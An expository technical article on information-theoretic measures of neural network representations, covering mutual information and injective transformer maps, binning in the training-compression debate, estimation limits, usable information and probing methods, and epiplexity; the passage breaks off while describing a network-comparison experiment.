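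Von Strauss rounded the activations themselves. Among prompts drawn from film reviews and web text, he found no collisions at full precision or at 8 bits in any of the Llama and Qwen models he tested. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in deeper layers. He also notes that if the allowed values are δ apart, rounding can make two vectors of d activations collide only if they were no more than δ√d apart, because it moves each activation by at most δ/2 and each vector by at most δ√d/2. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so rounding causes no collisions as long as δ is less than 1/64 of the smallest distance between the prompts' activation vectors. Among 100,000 equally likely prompts, even the 1,713 colliding pairs found at 4 bits would lower I(X;T) by at most 0.03 bits out of 16.6.

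If the last-token map is injective, I(X;T) = H(X) throughout training, from initialization to the finished model. For any property Y of the prompt, such as its language or whether it makes a false statement, I(Y;T) = I(X;Y) in every such layer, even in a model with random weights. Every such layer therefore contains information about whether the prompt is true, regardless of what the model has learned. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes language model training as lossy compression. Where the injectivity theorem applies, this cannot be true of the exact mutual information between prompts and these vectors, so any loss must appear at a coarser resolution.

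Mutual information does not measure how hard it is to recover the prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to recover ten-token English prompts from the last-layer activations of GPT-2 small. On web text, they recovered 35% of prompts exactly with their lowest-compute setting, 66.9% with their standard setting, and 97.5% with their highest-compute setting. On Wikipedia, the lowest-compute setting recovered only 10%. A published method from Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all of the first 100 web prompts, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with 18 to 31 for the slower methods. The mutual information is H(X) in every case, so the range from 10% to 100% reflects the method, the amount of compute and the type of text.

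Most of the failures were on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings are close together, so a small error can select the wrong token. Names and technical terms were recovered almost perfectly. These experiments used the activations at every position of a short prompt, in a small model from 2019. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues covers the last vector alone, but they leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work.

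### Bins and noise introduce a scale

To get a finite value that varies, researchers usually blur the activations by sorting them into bins or adding random noise, then compute the mutual information of the blurred version. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) notes that the finite values in an information plane usually require some such choice. Blurring hides differences smaller than a certain size, so the result depends on how far apart the activations are.

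Network A from the four-input example outputs 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 for inputs with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. From here on, C is a new network that outputs 0.48, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 for the same inputs. Like A, it classifies all four inputs correctly with a threshold of 0.5, and its exact I(X;T) is 2 bits. The table shows what happens when we divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and record only which bin each output falls in.

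| Number of bins | I(X; binned T) for A | I(X; binned T) for C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 7 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 30 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 99 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With three bins, all four of C's outputs fall in the middle bin. With four bins, an edge falls at 0.5 and separates the two labels. Any even number of bins has an edge there, while any odd number up to 23 puts all of C's outputs in one bin. Going from four bins to seven therefore lowers C's information from 1 bit to 0, even though the measurement is finer. The choice between three and four bins would determine whether a paper reported that C has lost everything about its input or that C and A are equal.

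Adding Gaussian noise to each output avoids the dependence on where bin edges fall, but the result still depends on the scale of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, A keeps more than 0.99 bits about the label and C keeps about 0.016 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.001, C keeps practically all the information about the label.

Stretching C's outputs away from 0.5 by a factor of 20 turns them into 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7. The stretch is invertible, so it does not change the exact mutual information. But with noise of 0.1 added afterward, the mutual information between the stretched outputs and the label is more than 0.9 bits, compared with 0.016 bits for C. Mutual information computed with added noise is therefore not invariant under invertible maps. This is useful when distances between activations matter, but proofs that rely on invariance no longer apply.

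It also matters whether the noise is in the network or only in the measurement. If it is only in the measurement, C still classifies every input correctly, and 0.016 bits is a badly misleading description of it. If the network itself adds the noise before the threshold, C is right only about 56% of the time, and 0.016 bits is a fair description.

### The dispute over compression during training

These calculations explain most of a long argument about whether networks compress their inputs as they learn. It began with Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who trained small networks of tanh neurons on a problem with twelve binary inputs. That makes 4,096 equally likely patterns, so H(X) is 12 bits. To calculate the information in each layer, they divided every neuron's range from −1 to 1 into 30 bins. They reported that the layers gained information about the label during a short fitting phase, then lost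 information about the input during a much longer compression phase. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, and believed that the compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

A tanh layer with almost any weights maps the 4,096 input patterns to 4,096 different vectors, so without binning, I(X;T) would have stayed at 12 bits in every hidden layer throughout training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby knew that exact mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one. They proposed adding a little noise to fix this, and the dispute was over what the blurred quantity shows.

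A single tanh neuron can produce a rise and a fall. Let its input be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and let its only weight grow during training.

| Weight | Neuron's outputs | Information with 30 bins | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | ±0.01, ±0.03 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | ±0.46, ±0.91 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | ±0.9999, ±1.0000 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

When the weight is small, the outputs are close to zero and fall into only two bins. As the weight grows, the outputs first spread across more bins, then collect in the two end bins as tanh flattens. The binned information therefore rises and then falls, even though the neuron always maps different inputs to different outputs. A ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight only spreads its positive outputs further apart.

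Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed the whole account in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018, with an updated journal version in 2019). They concluded that, in general, training does not have the two phases, compression does not cause good generalization (accuracy on new examples), and the randomness of gradient descent does not cause compression. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), they found no compression phase in ReLU networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Saxe and colleagues also report that compression appears just as well when each training step uses the whole dataset, which removes the randomness. When part of the input is irrelevant to the task, they report that hidden layers compress that part while fitting the labels, though the total information about the input may rise at the same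 time.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made mutual information well defined by adding noise to the network itself. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier work, which used bins or noise only when measuring. It also reports that tanh networks with noise of about 0.01 perform much like ordinary ones and learn closely related representations.

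In these noisy networks, I(X;T) fell when the representations of examples from the same class moved closer together. Network A shows why. With noise of 0.1, its I(X;T) is about 1.16 bits, made up of nearly 1 bit about the class and 0.16 bits about which of the class's two members was the input. If training moved the two members of each class to the same point, the 0.16 bits would disappear. Goldfeld and colleagues argue that the binned quantity in the earlier papers measures the same clustering. They also present evidence that compression may not cause generalization. In his later thesis, Shwartz-Ziv credits their study with clarifying the geometry of compression.

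So the early experiments had detected a real change in the distances between activations, but those distances don't affect exact mutual information. Clustering may well matter for classification, and researchers can study it by measuring distances directly, without choosing a number of bins.

Defenders of the information plane point out that computers store numbers with finite precision, so every actual layer takes finitely many values and I(X;T) is finite without any blurring by the researcher. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) made this argument in *Information Bottleneck* and analysed networks whose activations were quantised during training, so the networks themselves used the discrete values. At 4, 8 and 32 bits, hidden layers on the twelve-input problem compressed with tanh but not with ReLU. On MNIST, an 8-bit ReLU network compressed slightly.

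This answers the objection that bins are artificial, at least for the quantised network. It helps less with networks at normal precision, where the steps between values are so fine that examples rarely merge, so I(X;T) is finite but stays close to log₂ N. When tanh outputs do merge because they have rounded to 1, the amount of merging depends on how many digits the hardware keeps.

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) reports the most careful test so far. They trained 375 networks in which every neuron in the layers they studied outputs only 0 or 1, so I(X;T) is finite and can be estimated without binning. They also restricted most of their analysis to layers small enough for their samples to give reliable estimates. They trained on the twelve-input problem, MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs.

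Most of these networks did compress, with I(X;T) ending at least 25% below its highest value in a large majority of the experiments. In one MNIST network it ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which suggests that the layer was using about one pattern per digit. But in all the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, I(X;T) peaked in the first epoch (pass through the training data), whereas in binned tanh networks it starts low and rises first. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that small random weights give random binary patterns, which have high entropy, while in an ordinary network such weights give small activations that fill few bins. The first row of the tanh table shows the effect in an ordinary network.

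Networks that compressed more were not reliably more accurate on new examples. For each kind of network, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between final I(X;T) and accuracy across random initializations and strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A negative correlation means that networks with more compressed layers were more accurate.

| Data and network | Correlation of I(X;T) with accuracy |
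|---|---|
| MNIST, wide first layer | −0.76 |
| MNIST, with a narrow middle layer | +0.78 |
| Clothing images, with a narrow last hidden layer | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, standard convolutional network | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, variant of the same network | +0.49 |

Part of their explanation is that a layer can lose information about the input by discarding irrelevant details or by failing to learn the task, and I(X;T) falls either way. The networks were small, and their measure counts any final value below the peak as compression, even if the information was rising again at the end. The results are therefore weak evidence about large modern networks. They show that compression can happen when I(X;T) is finite and soundly estimated, and that compression alone does not predict generalization.

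Papers still disagree about whether networks compress information during training. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) presents fitting followed by compression as typical. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) compared binning with kernel density estimation, which in effect replaces each sample with a small smooth bump. The two methods led to different interpretations for ResNets, a common type of image network, where the kernel estimates showed no interpretable bottleneck dynamics. They broadly agreed for BERT, a language model. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* mentions a 2019 study that found compression even with ReLU when the task contained irrelevant information, and a 2023 study that found both phases in a large image network. Changing the activation function or the size of the bins or noise can reverse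 a finding, so citations of these results should report both.

### What samples can establish

Even if a quantity is finite and varies, there may be too little data to estimate it reliably. The simplest estimator counts how often each activation pattern occurs and calculates entropy from the frequencies. Nothnagel and Geiger tested it on 1,000 samples of independent binary neurons whose true entropy they knew. The true entropy grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the estimate began to fall short at seven or eight neurons and then levelled off at log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits. By then nearly every sample has a unique pattern, so the estimator returns about the logarithm of the sample size, however large the true entropy is.

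By their rule, 10,000 samples are enough for about ten binary neurons, and 800 samples for seven. They criticize an earlier study of binary networks for using only 60,000 samples with layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million possible patterns. They apply the same criticism to the work of Lorenzen and colleagues, where eight neurons with 8-bit activations have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns and a reliable estimate could require 10³⁵ samples. Far fewer samples are enough if a layer uses few of its possible patterns, but nobody knows that in advance. An estimate close to log₂ N, where N is the number of samples, is a warning sign that there are too few. The criticism applies less to the twelve-input problem, because its 4,096 patterns are the entire distribution and a calculation over all of them involves no sampling.

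A better estimator can only help so far. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that if a lower bound on mutual information must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution, then its value from N samples cannot exceed a quantity that grows like log N. The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose that 10,000 samples are all different. A continuous variable, with infinite entropy, would give that result. But so would a variable with 5 billion equally likely values, 99% of the time, and its entropy is only 32 bits. The samples cannot tell the two apart, so nobody can use them to guarantee much more than 32 bits. To guarantee 100 bits in this way would take more than 100 trillion samples. (The contrastive estimators that researchers use in training have a lower ceiling still.)

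The theorem limits what samples alone can guarantee. Stronger guarantees are possible with assumptions about the distribution or knowledge of how the network computes T. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues show that I(X;T) = H(X) for transformers by analysing the architecture, without estimating anything.

Estimates below the ceiling can still be wrong. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż and colleagues tested many estimators by applying injective maps to distributions with known mutual information. The maps don't change the true value, but they often changed the estimates. An estimator that does well on normal distributions, the usual test case, may therefore do badly on other distributions with the same mutual information. A trained layer's activations need not be normal, and their distribution changes during training, so an estimate can drift even when the true value stays constant.

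Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) are more hopeful in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. They propose a protocol for neural-network estimators that includes checks of whether an estimate is reliable and statistically consistent. They find that estimation can succeed even with few samples and many dimensions, provided a few dimensions capture the dependence between the two variables. This condition excludes the case in which T identifies every input, because the true mutual information is then too large for samples to confirm.

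A researcher can also run a small version of the *Beyond Normal* test on a particular network. They estimate I(X;T), apply an invertible map to the activations, such as rescaling, and estimate again with the same settings. The map doesn't change the true value, so if the two estimates differ by 3 bits, at least one is wrong by 1.5 bits or more.

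## Choose who reads the representation

Mutual information counts everything that any decoder could extract from a representation, even one that nobody could train or run. Networks A and B from the four-input example therefore get the same score, although a simple threshold recovers the label from A but not from B. The main fix is to specify a set of allowed decoders and count only what the best of them can extract.

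### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, worked this idea out under the name V-information. The V stands for a predictive family, the set of decoders that an observer may use. Each decoder f receives either a value of T or an empty input, written ∅, and outputs a probability for every possible label. The definition uses two entropies:

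H_V(Y) = the lowest average of log₂(1/f[∅](Y)) that any f in V can reach,

H_V(Y|T) = the lowest average of log₂(1/f[T](Y)) that any f in V can reach.

Both are cross-entropy losses, without T in the first case and with it in the second. Usable information is the drop from one to the other:

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Xu and colleagues add a condition called optional ignorance. If some decoder in V can output a set of probabilities, V must also contain a decoder that outputs those probabilities whatever it receives. An observer can then always ignore T, so seeing T never worsens its best predictions and usable information is never negative. Most machine-learning models meet the condition, because setting some weights to zero makes them ignore their input.

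If V contains every possible decoder, the best one outputs the true probabilities P(Y|T), its loss is H(Y|T), and usable information equals I(Y;T). With a smaller family, the best decoder's probabilities may differ from the true ones, and the KL divergence between them adds to the loss. Usable information then equals I(Y;T) minus that divergence, as long as V can still guess the label's true frequencies.

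The same definition also leads to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Suppose Y is a vector of real numbers and V contains models that predict Y with a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of T and whose variance is fixed. Usable information is then proportional to R², so anyone who reports an R² for a layer has already chosen an observer.

### Encryption

Suppose an opponent uses RSA, a public-key system, to encrypt messages about their plans, and we intercept the messages and know the public key. With unlimited computing time, we could recover the text exactly, so the encrypted messages have the same mutual information with the plans as the plain text does. But for a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted messages contain almost no usable information about the plans, while the plain text contains a lot. Decrypting the messages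 therefore increases the usable information without increasing the mutual information.

Restricting the observer to decoders in V breaks the data processing inequality. Let g be some processing step, such as decryption. Applying a decoder h to g(T) is the same as applying the combined decoder "g, then h" to T. If V contains that combination for every h in V, the observer could already do the processing, so g cannot increase usable information. Otherwise, g may increase it by doing processing that the observer couldn't. Xu and colleagues see this as the reason to learn features, since a layer can do processing that a simple decoder on the raw pixels could not.

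Mutual information between two variables is the same in both directions, but usable information can differ, so its notation has an arrow. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product. For an observer limited to fast programs, the primes therefore have much more usable information about the product than the product has about the primes.

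### Networks A and B again

For four inputs with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, A outputs 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and B outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The label's entropy is 1 bit. Let the observer use logistic decoders, which compute wT + b for some weight w and offset b and map the result to a probability between 0 and 1. On A, a steep curve centered on 0.5 brings the loss as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit.

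It is exactly zero on B. Replacing every T by 1 − T swaps 0.1 with 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.8, and the two values in each pair share a label. A rising curve therefore has the same loss as its falling mirror image. Because the logistic loss is convex in w and b, averaging the two settings gives w = 0 and a loss no higher than either. The best logistic decoder on B therefore ignores T and predicts ½.

If the decoder can also use T², it can separate B's labels, because −T² + T − 0.1275 is positive for 0.2 and 0.8 and negative for 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying this expression by 200 before the squashing brings the loss down to about 0.0015 bits, and larger multiples bring it closer to zero, so both networks now have 1 bit.

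| Allowed decoders | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| T itself as the probability of label 1, or a constant guess | 0.76 bits | 0 bits |
| Logistic in T | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One threshold, with any probability on each side | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Logistic in T and T² | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Every function of T | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The networks are the same in every row. "B has no usable information about the label" is true in the second row and false in the fourth, so the statement has no meaning until someone names the family. They also have to name it before measuring, because otherwise they could pick whichever row suits their argument.

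The decoder family determines which changes to T affect its usable information. A logistic decoder can adjust its weights and bias to compensate for any shift or rescaling of T, and when T has many activations, for multiplication by any invertible matrix. These changes therefore don't affect the usable information. If the size of the weights is limited, the decoder can't always compensate, and doubling the activations may increase the usable information.

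Usable information is an average, so it can be positive even when the observation makes some individual predictions worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a 2026 paper that uses the measure, also describes a pointwise version, which compares the decoder's probability for the correct label with and without the observation. It is negative when the observation lowers that probability. With a threshold at 0.15 on B, the best decoder gives label 0 a probability of 1 below the threshold and label 1 a probability of ⅔ above it. The pointwise values are 1 bit for input 1, 0.41 bits for inputs 2 and 4, and −0.58 bits for input 3, where the decoder gives the wrong label the higher probability. Their average is the 0.31 bits in the table.

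A limited observer also makes estimation easier. Samples alone cannot guarantee that mutual information is large, but Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information is close to the true value with high probability if the family of predictors is simple enough. Their bound applies, for example, to linear predictors with weights of total size at most 1 when the vectors T and Y have length at most 1. With a million samples, the estimate is then within about 0.05 bits of the true value with 90% probability, regardless of how many activations the layer has. The guarantee is much weaker for large neural decoders because they can overfit.

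### The argument against simple probes

The choice of observer has caused the most trouble in probing. A researcher freezes a language model, takes the vector it computes for each word, and trains a probe to predict a property of the word, such as its part of speech, from that vector. If the probe is accurate, the researcher may conclude that the model has learned grammar. Many researchers preferred simple probes because they feared that a powerful probe would learn the task by itself.

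Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. They treat probing as a way to estimate I(Y;T). The loss of any probe is at least H(Y|T), so H(Y) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(Y;T), and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex.

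Pimentel and colleagues' next step undermines probing itself. They assume that the model never gives the same vector to two different words in context. The vectors then have exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, as with the injective transformers above. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a property of language and not of the model.

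They also ran an experiment on eleven languages, comparing BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 multi-layer probes with different settings and kept the best. The table shows part-of-speech results for four of the languages, in bits.

| Language | Entropy of the tags | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | BERT's gain |
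|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

BERT was ahead in only five of the eleven languages. It was ahead in all eleven on labeling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, but by at most 12% of the labels' entropy.

The gain cannot be negative if mutual information is computed exactly. If every BERT vector is distinct, each one identifies its word, and anyone who knows the word can look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning that lookup from a finite training set. So even an experiment designed to estimate mutual information measured what particular probes could extract after training on particular data. The theorem is still true, but it assumes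 an ability to extract information that no researcher has. Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this and recommend that future work define and measure how easy information is to extract.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to check how much of a score comes from the probe. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The random tags have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then train the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and call the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity.

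They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one, so its extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorizing words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

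Pimentel and colleagues object that memorization is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't be penalized for it. They also note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task an odd standard for measuring grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. The assumption is doubtful because each random tag depends only on the word, and the word may be very easy to read from the representation.

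*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. If encoding means mutual information, an invertible encoder encodes the random tags just as fully. High selectivity supports the narrower claim that this family of probes learns the real property from T better than it learns an arbitrary labeling of the words.

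The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state, which means copying it into another run of the model, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions in the chain, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

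### Description length and conditional probing

A probe's final accuracy does not show how much effort it took to extract the labels from the representations. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring that effort as the length of a message that transmits the labels. A sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat for each remaining block. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

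Suppose there are 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, and the probe learns the rule after 10 examples on one representation and after 500 on another. The final accuracy is the same, but the messages take roughly 10 and 500 bits. Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights instead of its training examples. They reported that the two codes agreed and gave more stable results than accuracy did.

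Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and three colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with comparisons against a baseline such as fastText. Let W be the baseline. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give the quantity as

I_V(T → Y | W) = H_V(Y|W) − H_V(Y|T,W).

To estimate the conditional measure, a researcher trains one probe on the baseline W alone and another on W together with the representation T, then subtracts the second loss from the first. The result can differ greatly from the difference between separate scores for W and T. Suppose the label consists of two independent bits, and W reveals one of them and T the other. The conditional measure gives T 1 bit, while subtracting the separate scores gives 0, because W and T each score 1 bit alone. When Hewitt and his colleagues conditioned on context-free word vectors,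 they found that part-of-speech information was accessible at deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested.

With exact mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues' gain is already a conditional measure, because the representation T determines the baseline. A limited probe may be unable to work out the baseline from T, so conditional probing supplies it. Without it, the probe had to relearn fastText from BERT, which probably caused the negative gains.

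### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how predictable a chosen label becomes, but not how much an observer has to learn to predict it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure that amount for whole datasets.

Finzi and colleagues start from a paradox. A deterministic computation cannot increase Shannon information, and it can increase Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs the data) only by about the length of the program that performs it. Yet AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and games against itself, ended up with megabytes of strategy in its weights, and synthetic data, which models generate from what they already have, helps train other models. Finzi and colleagues trace the paradox to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing time.

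Their definition gives the observer a time limit and looks for the shortest description of the data in two parts. One part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets within the time limit. The other is the data X, encoded with those probabilities. The best program P* minimizes

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of P* in bits is the epiplexity, the structure the observer can learn. The average number of bits still needed to encode the data using P* is the time-bounded entropy, which is noise to this observer.

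A pseudorandom generator shows how time-bounded entropy and epiplexity differ. Suppose it stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. But to an observer who cannot break the generator, the output looks like close to a million bits of noise with almost no structure, so its time-bounded entropy is very large and its epiplexity is tiny.

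Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate the program's length from training. Their simpler method records the loss on each new batch before the network trains on it and adds up how far each loss lies above the final one. This sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. If the same fall takes a thousand tokens, the estimate is a thousand bits. On pure noise the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. They repeat this for different model sizes and amounts of training and keep the combination with the shortest total description for the available compute.

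Voita and Titov's message is similar, but it also includes the bits below the final loss. They prefer a short message, because it means a probe learns the task quickly from the representation, whereas Finzi and colleagues look for training data with high epiplexity.

The area method is a heuristic, as they acknowledge. Their more rigorous alternative trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and adds up the KL divergence between the two at each step. It is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the area method. The area estimates are usually several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank datasets alike. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that training a representation directly on epiplexity would require a differentiable signal that takes little compute per batch, which neither method provides.

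One experiment uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbors, and there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the row 48 steps after a starting row of 64 cells, and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of output. The starting row determines the result, so the Shannon entropy of the result given the start is zero under every rule, and any difference between rules can come only from the observer's limits.

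| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | falls quickly, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 | makes no progress | maximal | about zero |
| 54 | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Rule 15 copies each cell's left neighbor and flips it, so 48 steps amount to a simple shift. Rule 30 looks random to a network with limited compute. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways, which the network can keep learning about. The programs for the three rules are almost identical, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from its data.

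Most of the information in natural data is noise by this measure. Using models of up to 160 million parameters, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games, and the least in small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of pixels. They suggest text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers so widely.

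They also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any given task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task. Their chess experiment gives a mild example. They trained some models on each game's moves followed by the final board, and others on the board followed by the moves. The board-first order is harder and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but about equal at solving puzzles.

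### Whether the choice of family is arbitrary

All these measures depend on the choice of observer, so a sceptic can raise a serious objection that if we can choose any family of decoders, we can get any ranking of the representations. For example, suppose the decoders first swap the values 0.2 and 0.9 and then apply a logistic curve. For this family, B has 1 bit of usable information about the label and A has none, the reverse of the ordinary logistic result. Nothing in the definition of usable information rules out the swap.

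Using mutual information is also a choice of reader, because it allows every possible function as a decoder. That suits a claim that no decoder could recover a diagnosis, but not a claim about a linear classifier. The objection holds against statements such as "this layer contains more information" when they are made with no reader in mind, but it is much weaker against claims that involve one. Nobody is going to attach the swapping decoder to A, so its result on A is irrelevant to deciding whether to deploy A.

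| Claim about the representation | Family that suits it |
|---|---|
| The network as it stands predicts well | its own next layers, with their weights fixed |
| The rest of the network could learn to use this property | the same next layers, with their weights retrained |
| A cheap classifier on top will work | linear decoders, trained on the number of examples available |
| An attacker will not recover a private attribute | the strongest decoders an attacker could run |

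The network's own next layers are the easiest choice to defend, because they actually read the representation. But if their weights are fixed, usable information is little more than the ordinary loss measured from a different baseline, as in the first row of the table for A and B. If their weights are retrained, a deep stack of layers may be able to undo so much of the encoding that usable information comes close to mutual information. Almudévar and Ortega describe an intermediate choice, a fixed head with a limited set of maps into it, which connects usable information to stitching.

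When choosing a family of models to represent an attacker, it is safer to pick one that is too large than one that is too small, because a weak family can make a leaky representation look private. Training an encoder to hide an attribute from one chosen family carries the same risk, since a model outside that family may still recover the attribute.

When no particular reader is the obvious choice, it helps to report results for several families of readers, from simple to flexible. Almudévar and Ortega point out that two representations can look different to a rigid reader and identical to a more expressive one. For example, a linear probe predicts parts of speech better from ELMo's second layer than from its context-free word vectors, but this advantage disappears with a one-hidden-layer probe. Pimentel and colleagues take this as a sign that the second layer makes the information more accessible,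 and the two results together support that interpretation better than either would alone.

Fixing the observer in advance also means fixing how it learns. Finzi and colleagues criticize usable information because it limits the decoder but not the time or data needed to find it, so the best decoder in V may be one that no realistic training run would reach. A comparison of two layers should therefore use the same probe architecture, weight penalty, training set and tuning budget for both, all chosen beforehand.

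### Readable information that the network ignores

Even a well-chosen probe cannot show that a network uses the information the probe extracts. We can add a second neuron to network A that outputs 1 for inputs 1 and 2 and 0 for inputs 3 and 4, and set its weight in the head to zero. A logistic probe on the layer then separates the first two inputs from the last two perfectly, so the usable information about that property is 1 bit. Conditional probing with the first neuron as the baseline also gives 1 bit for the second neuron, because a logistic decoder can extract no information about this property from the first. Yet setting the second neuron to zero on every input changes none of A's decisions.

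Testing whether the network uses a property requires an intervention. The researcher changes the activations that hold the property, leaves the others alone, runs the remaining layers and checks whether the decisions change. Choosing the network's own head as the observer doesn't replace this test, because that only shows how well the output predicts Y. The head may rely on another property associated with Y in the data.

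## Compare two networks

Researchers often want to know whether two networks have learned the same thing. The networks might be two copies trained from different random weights, or a large model and a small one trained to imitate it. Mutual information seems to offer a direct test. We give both networks the same inputs, record their representations T₁ and T₂, and calculate

score = I(T₁;T₂) / H(T₁,T₂).

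The denominator is the joint entropy, the total information in the two layers taken together. The score is 0 for independent layers and can be at most 1.

### The shared-information score

A team in a research sprint at SERI MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, tried this score on networks that take five bits as input. They trained 20 networks to return the first bit and another 20 on a random function, which gives each of the 32 possible inputs an arbitrary but fixed answer. A network can copy a bit in many ways but can learn a random function only by memorizing it, so the team expected the networks trained on the random function to resemble each other more. They counted two activation vectors as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001 per neuron on average, and averaged the score over all pairs of layers.

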